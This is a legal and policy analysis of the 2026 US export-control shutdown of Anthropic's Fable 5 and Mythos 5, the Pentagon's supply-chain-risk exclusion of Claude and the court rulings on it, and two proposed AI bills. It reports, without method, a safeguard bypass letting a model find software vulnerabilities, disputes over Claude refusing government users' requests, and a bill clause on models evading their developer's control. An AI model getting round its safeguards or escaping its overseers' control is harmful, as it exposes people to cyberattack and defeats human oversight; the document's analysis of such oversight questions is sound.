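The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act. When its government wanted two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary system of testing frontier models.

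### A voluntary framework and a release

The 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners.

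Under section 3(c) of the order, none of this authorises a mandatory licence for AI models. But section 5 preserves departments' existing legal powers, so the order did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls. A developer could still have reasonably concluded that nobody needed permission to release a model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that used it for cyber defence.

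Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Accounts differ on whether officials then approved it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that the government had simply not objected, but a source in another Axios report said that it had explicitly approved the release. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before the release, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had also damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to the list of 111 that officials had approved for access to Mythos.

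### Ninety minutes

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy said he was worried about every developer's frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

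The government and Anthropic describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to The AI Daily Brief, Anthropic says officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 pm call to take both models down within 90 minutes, with no explanation of the threat. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, replied that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings, which they treated as proof.

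At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals in the United States, including its own employees. The requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Commerce would also decide on any licence application.

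Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so by about 10 pm it had shut both models down for everyone. The order was written as a restriction but had the effect of a withdrawal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it.

### The return of the models

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. In the first, on 26 June, he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model. Fable 5 stayed offline. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" (the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands) and that the safeguards were appropriate.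 He could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order, objects that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

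Officials reportedly first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think no developer can build. Anthropic returned its models to the market without meeting that demand. Commerce never published a test that the company had to pass, so outsiders can't tell whether the new filter, the commitments or something else ended the dispute.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

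Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, without publishing the requirement or asking for comments first. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. No earlier letter had covered foreign nationals everywhere.

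The letter relied on two legal bases, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

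Both the statute and the regulation have gaps as grounds for Lutnick's letter. The statute provides for consultation between agencies and public notice when the government identifies an emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the U.S. House of Representatives from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that procedure. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but his letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

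A more basic objection is that nothing left the country. Under the regulations, a company also exports technology if it releases the technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not cover remote access.

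Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that access could gradually transfer a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival laboratory sends the model a huge number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreign national in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

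The second reply is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to develop or use something that export law restricts, such as software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. It supports restricting dangerous answers much better than it supports banning all use, since a novelist in Toronto who asks Fable 5 for help with a plot receives no such information. To justify blocking her access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate her requests from an attacker's, and the two sides disagreed about that from the start.

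Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, whereas Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". The objection about remote access looks stronger than the replies, because Commerce would have to depart from advice that the industry had followed for years. BIS used a different approach in November 2026 to stop companies from China and some other countries from renting advanced chips remotely. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send the chips to the overseas data centres that serve such companies, so BIS did not have to treat the rental itself as an export.

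### The case for acting that evening

The officials may have been right about the danger even though their legal basis was weak. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the same model with filters. When a technically competent company showed that the filters had failed in one place, officials could not know how extensive the failure was, and attackers might have found out before they did.

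David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says that before the government sent the letter, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that they used export controls reluctantly after Anthropic refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order. One official wanted Fable 5 offline until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic hosts both models, so it could restore them quickly if the fear proved exaggerated.

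Some officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Such use would make the case for acting quickly much stronger, but Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that the original report, in Semafor, did not explain what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

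Anthropic tested the bypass by giving other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the only attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask.

These results suggest that the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They don't rule out a variant that would unlock much more, which is the more serious worry. But that worry applies to every highly capable model with imperfect filters, and officials said they had no plans to restrict others, because none had reached Mythos's level. To justify an immediate order on this ground, the government would need some evidence that a worse bypass was likely within weeks, and it has published none.

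### What had anyone assessed before the letter?

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on his budget on 14 July. His prepared statement in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) did not mention Anthropic. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said assessment belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI, its AI testing office. He did not identify a particular CAISI assessment in the reported answers.

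| Possible basis for the order | Who did the work | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Fable 5's safeguards before its release | The US government, the UK's institute, private testers and Anthropic | Anthropic's summary |
| The report on the bypass | Amazon | Descriptions by Anthropic and Moussouris |
| A review of Amazon's report | The NSA | Officials' reported statement that it was proof |
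| An evaluation of the risks of wider access | CAISI, if Kessler meant a specific study | No result or date |

CAISI may well have assessed Fable 5 before 12 June. The lack of a published evaluation is only weak evidence that it didn't, because officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*). Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but does not say when CAISI tested the old ones.

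If CAISI tested the filters before the letter, Lutnick restricted the model even though his own department's experts thought highly of them. He could have had a good reason, since even very strong filters may be too weak for such a capable model. If CAISI tested them only afterwards, he acted before his assessors had finished. Lutnick's account slightly supports the second possibility. After lifting the controls, he wrote that the department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

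The NSA's review is therefore the only government assessment that officials are known to have cited that day. The NSA had less than a day to examine Amazon's report, and it had reportedly wanted export controls before the report existed. Its engineers may have been right, but an agency that has been pressing for a measure is a poor choice to judge the evidence for it.

### Who decided?

The decision was legally Lutnick's, but several senior officials took part, including Bessent, Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences. Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off and that this one had not gone through such a review. The informal calls were faster, but no other department had to record its agreement or doubts.

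Members of Congress could not work out who assessed the models and who decided either. On 18 June the four House members asked Lutnick who had prepared the technical evaluations and who could restore access. In August a group of senators was still asking, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which officials evaluate models, which decide, and how a company can respond to the evidence.

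Once the models were offline, the NSA, the Treasury and the White House science office joined technical talks led by Commerce, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Lutnick then judged whether Anthropic had done enough, much as Italy's data protection authority had with ChatGPT.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Independent review was the weakest part of the procedure. Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under that act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on judicial review. Commerce therefore did not have to give Anthropic the written warning and chance to comply that other licence holders normally get, and Anthropic could not ask a court to set the order aside just because its reasoning was poor or its evidence was thin.

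A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that the government violated the Constitution, as Ralls did when it had to sell its wind farms without seeing the evidence. It can also argue that Commerce exceeded its powers under the statute, but that claim is hard to win without the Administrative Procedure Act. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency has violated a specific prohibition in a statute. A disagreement about what counts as a "release" of technology might not qualify, so a court could reject the challenge without deciding whether answering a prompt is an export.

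Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to annul the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after access returned. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

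The order lasted 18 days, which was too short for a court to rule on it through ordinary proceedings. Commerce can use the same legal theory against another model, and a developer that receives a similar letter will know no more about whether it is legal than Anthropic did.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption for Mythos 5, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to Axios reporting cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

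OpenAI lost less than Anthropic, since its customers had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6. But this restriction was even harder to review, because OpenAI had agreed to a request, so there was no order to challenge. The request was also not quite ordinary. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the 2 June order.

The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In early November, officials were still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The executive order does not define a "trusted partner" or set a date by which a model may go to everyone else, so developers and the government could in theory restrict a model to a small group indefinitely,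 as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out.

### Licensing or flexibility?

Many critics say the government now has a licensing system without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects that Congress never explicitly authorised one, although it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. Transformer says truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this the worst version of it because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

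Some critics also suspect retaliation, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denies any connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The delay of GPT-5.6 gives his denial some support, since OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the government. The comparison is not conclusive, because OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.

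Kessler defended the government's freedom to act case by case, telling the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. According to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, he also expected further rules on frontier models and described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards across the government. There is a good argument for some flexibility at the beginning, because models change within months and a rule from spring 2026 might have missed the weakness that Amazon found. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, accepts that policy on new technology often starts with individual cases, but warns that those cases can become a rule that nobody debated.

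The argument for flexibility weakens with time. BIS put its November rule on chips into force on publication and invited comments for 60 days afterwards, so it can write general rules quickly. It could have published a similar rule for AI models, stating which capabilities require a licence and what evidence BIS would need to lift the requirement.

Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. On the day of the order, it called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay earlier that month, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a standard evaluation process and remedies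 milder than a shutdown. The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Members of Congress have since introduced bills on the subject.

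## How closely did the courts check the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude?

Two courts have ruled on the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, which came before the export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No court ruled on the export order. In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, invoked two statutes to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and bar its Claude models from defence contracts. A federal judge in California found one designation unlawful in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

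The measure restricted government procurement and left Claude on sale to everyone else. A buyer ordinarily needs much less justification than a regulator, since it can choose another supplier. But the Pentagon also made a formal finding that an AI product endangered national security, and stopped other companies from using it in their work for the department. The two cases are still the fullest court test of an official finding that an AI product is a risk, because both courts had to decide whether the government's assessment in front of them was good enough.

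### What the two statutes require

Congress passed section 3252 of Title 10 because it feared that foreign agents or other enemies would attack military networks through suppliers, as U.S. District Judge Rita Lin explains in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security, which Judge Gregory Katsas describes in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

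| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense | The head of the agency |
| Whom the decider must consult | Procurement or other relevant officials. Pentagon rules add a joint recommendation based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence | The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, who make a joint recommendation |
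| What the decider must find in writing | The exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and milder measures are not reasonably available | The same, and which purchases the order covers |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Which court reviews | A federal district court, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Only the D.C. Circuit, if the supplier petitions within 60 days of notice |

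Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to tell committees of Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work.

The definitions of risk are similar but differ in a few important words. Under section 3252, the risk is that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 has "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert".

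### From ultimatum to designation

US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It said existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself.

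| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept the term or become a supply chain risk. He also raises the Defense Production Act, which he might use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces the designation and forbids military contractors any commercial activity with the company |
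| 2 March | Under Secretary Emil Michael writes the risk memorandum |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination under both statutes |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the letters. Michael emails Amodei that the two sides are "very close" to a contract |
| 5 March | The Pentagon gives its offices 180 days to remove Claude |

The risk memorandum came just a weekend after the announcement on Friday 27 February. Michael, who wrote it, ran research and engineering and had been negotiating with Amodei by email since December. The Pentagon's regulation assigned the assessment to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, which would have kept it separate from the negotiations. Michael told the court that reorganisations in 2025 had moved AI assessments to his office because of its expertise. His staff may well have understood AI better, but nobody had amended the regulation, and he did not say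 that the intelligence office was unavailable.

His four pages are the only analysis behind the designation. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He also cited Anthropic's contract terms and press statements as reasons the risk had grown.

The claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation did not hold up in the lawsuit. Once Anthropic hands over a finished model, it cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Michael repeated the claim in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of the next one a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. That argument has some basis, because testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the department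 tests each new version and decides when to install it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin decided most of the claims in Anthropic's favour. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage. She held that a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary under that section, even if it is stubborn and the department no longer trusts it.

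She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures. He stated in his determination that none were available, but no document, including his letters to Congress, discussed any. The department could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. Government lawyers answered that ordinary procurement rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that those rules appear to cover subcontractors too.

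The order of events counted heavily against the government, because Lin inferred from it that officials had written the assessment to justify a decision Hegseth had already made. Apart from a contractor's background report of 26 February, which she thought showed none of the alleged dangers, all the government's evidence for the designation dated from after the announcement. The Supreme Court had accepted in *Biden v. Texas* (2022) that officials may prefer an outcome before they formally decide, but the agency in that case took six weeks to reconsider, while Michael produced his memorandum in one business day.

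Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no hearing before the designation. Applying the *Mathews* test, she noted that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about access to deployed models if anyone had shown it the memorandum. She added that officials had shown none of the urgency that justifies freezing assets without warning.

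Some of her other evidence is weaker. She thought it inconsistent that agencies discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon called the company a threat, but a government can sensibly use one model to find flaws in its software and refuse to depend on another in combat. Michael's email of 4 March is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim, because a new contract would not stop a company that meant to sabotage its own product.

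Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and barred the agencies she found liable from carrying out the measures. The government had already conceded that no statute let Hegseth prohibit contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers. Her ruling also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

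The section 4713 order has applied throughout. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, two weeks after Lin temporarily blocked the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. However, they agreed to hear the case quickly.

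On 25 September the court upheld the order by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks, whatever the company's motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

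The majority found ample support for the order in Claude's refusals of requests from government users and in a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Lin had considered both and given them little weight. The refusals in her record involved requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute, an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had then told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

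Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim about deployed models. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply updates.

The government's case does not depend on sabotage, because a commander who has planned an operation around Claude may lose people if it unexpectedly refuses an instruction, even if the developer meant well. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that decisions about war should remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, argues that a supplier creates an operational risk whenever it can withhold a critical technology or set conditions on its use.

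Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. The majority called this harmless because notice would not have changed his decision. It also found that the department had not violated due process, because it had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then let the company contest it. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

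On retaliation, the majority relied on Anthropic's earlier dealings with the department. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), observes that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and had still received the $200 million agreement. The department kept negotiating even after Amodei published an essay on AI weapons in January. It acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the contract term, so Katsas concluded that Anthropic's refusal, not its advocacy, had caused the exclusion.

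Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought section 4713, like section 3252, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). On that reading, Hegseth had no power to issue the order, so she did not need to decide whether he had also violated the First Amendment.

### Why the results differ

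The statutes' wording explains much of the difference between the rulings. The majority held that Congress wrote a broader rule in section 4713 than in section 3252, and did not say that Lin had misread section 3252. Section 4713's "any person" is plainly broader than section 3252's "an adversary". "Manipulate" is less clear. It follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the same list, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the law pointed to a different kind of threat.

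The majority's reading would also cover almost any commercial AI model, because a developer that trains its model not to help build chemical weapons is also controlling how the model works. If nearly every supplier meets the definition, the main limits on the Pentagon are the findings that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not available. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the department could choose not to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority accepted that milder measures were not available.

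The definition also determined which facts mattered. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might secretly damage its own product and found none, whereas the majority needed only evidence that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do, which the company says openly. But Anthropic and the Pentagon had quarrelled over restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", Claude's training would have stayed the same, and so would the risk that the majority described. The government similarly told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a sign that the contract dispute had not been the real reason for the designation.

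The courts also differed in how much they deferred to the government. Steptoe explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved unclear wording in the government's favour because national security was at stake. This was a considerable concession, since judges have normally decided for themselves what an unclear statute means since *Loper Bright*. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but held that even the greatest deference could not make up for the lack of any concrete reason to suspect sabotage. She also held that courts owe the government no deference on what the First Amendment means.

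The courts also assigned the burden of proof for retaliation differently. The D.C. Circuit majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin required it to show that speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Her case also included Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which are harder to explain as protection for military systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

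Lin and the majority disagreed most sharply about how to treat an assessment written after the announcement. Lin thought Hegseth had publicly made up his mind on 27 February, which cast doubt on everything his officials wrote the following week. The majority treated his post that day as a statement of intent and the determination of 3 March as the decision. It then held that advance notice would have changed nothing, so Hegseth benefited from having been firm. This is a troubling way to judge whether a lack of notice was harmless, because it gives suppliers the least protection when the official has already decided. The reaffirmation in June offers some support for the majority's conclusion, but by then the department had been defending the order in court for three months.

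A ruling five weeks earlier makes that conclusion look more doubtful. The Chinese company Hesai had challenged its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The D.C. Circuit held that the government must normally notify a company and show it the unclassified evidence before applying such a label, and it refused to presume that a reply would have changed nothing. Lin relied on that ruling. The Pentagon could answer that it was at war and did not want contractors to build Claude into more systems. But it also gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so waiting a few weeks for Anthropic's answer would probably have done little harm.

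Lin checked much more closely whether the stated reasons matched the evidence. But neither court carried out a merits review, and neither could order new tests. Suppose engineers gave the military version of Claude 1,000 lawful requests from past exercises and it refused 4, while a competitor's model refused 3. Hegseth could still decide that one refusal in 250 is too many in combat, but he would have to explain why he accepted the competitor's model. A proper assessment would have supplied figures like these, which would have been more useful to a reviewer than Michael's four pages.

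### Where the two cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

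In California, the government appealed in April against Lin's temporary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. After the September ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in California, so Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation. The injunction doesn't help Anthropic much with defence work, because the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under section 4713. Mondaq advises contractors that they need not remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

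## What would the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act change?

The Pentagon excluded Claude under laws about suppliers, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market under a law about exports. Congress wrote none of these laws to deal with dangerous AI models. House members introduced two bills for that purpose on 23 July 2026, but Congress has passed neither. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before it does any harm, and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security step in after an incident.

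### What Commerce could order

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, its release or the company's own internal use of it, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The danger must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also play one of three parts in the incident:

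1. It helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The $1 billion damage threshold applies to each incident separately. If attackers used one trick to break into 1,000 small companies and did $5 million of damage to each, the total would be $5 billion. But if a court counted each break-in as a separate incident, none would come near the threshold.

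The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which requires the risk to be close but not the disaster itself. A model on sale today that might cause a catastrophe in three years arguably presents that risk already. In the phenformin case, by contrast, the judge asked whether serious harm was likely before the ordinary procedure could finish. A court might well apply the same test to the bill, but the bill does not require it.

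The bill also partly settles what to compare a model with. It excludes the risk from information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model). In the invented experiment with amateur attackers, the engineers would therefore compare the model with a search engine, not a rival product. Anthropic's main technical defence in June was that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. That would probably not be a complete answer under this definition, although Anthropic could argue that help from a rival's public model is also "publicly available".

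The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, purposes or channels of access, or let the model run only with specified safeguards. The order would normally extend to later versions of the model and to new models trained on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could probably keep using them.

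### Assessment and decision in one office

Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to set out the facts and the main reasons in writing. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department would also have to apply them to the model and attach the resulting technical assessment. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish methods, and a Secretary who expected to use the power might choose not to, so that no assessment would be needed. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination, with or without an assessment.

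The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official appointed by the Secretary, but could act without that official's agreement. If they disagreed, the bill would not require the Secretary to give a detailed explanation like the one the European Commission must give when it departs from its medicines experts' advice. Private assessors of the largest developers, called independent verification organizations, would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could decline to act.

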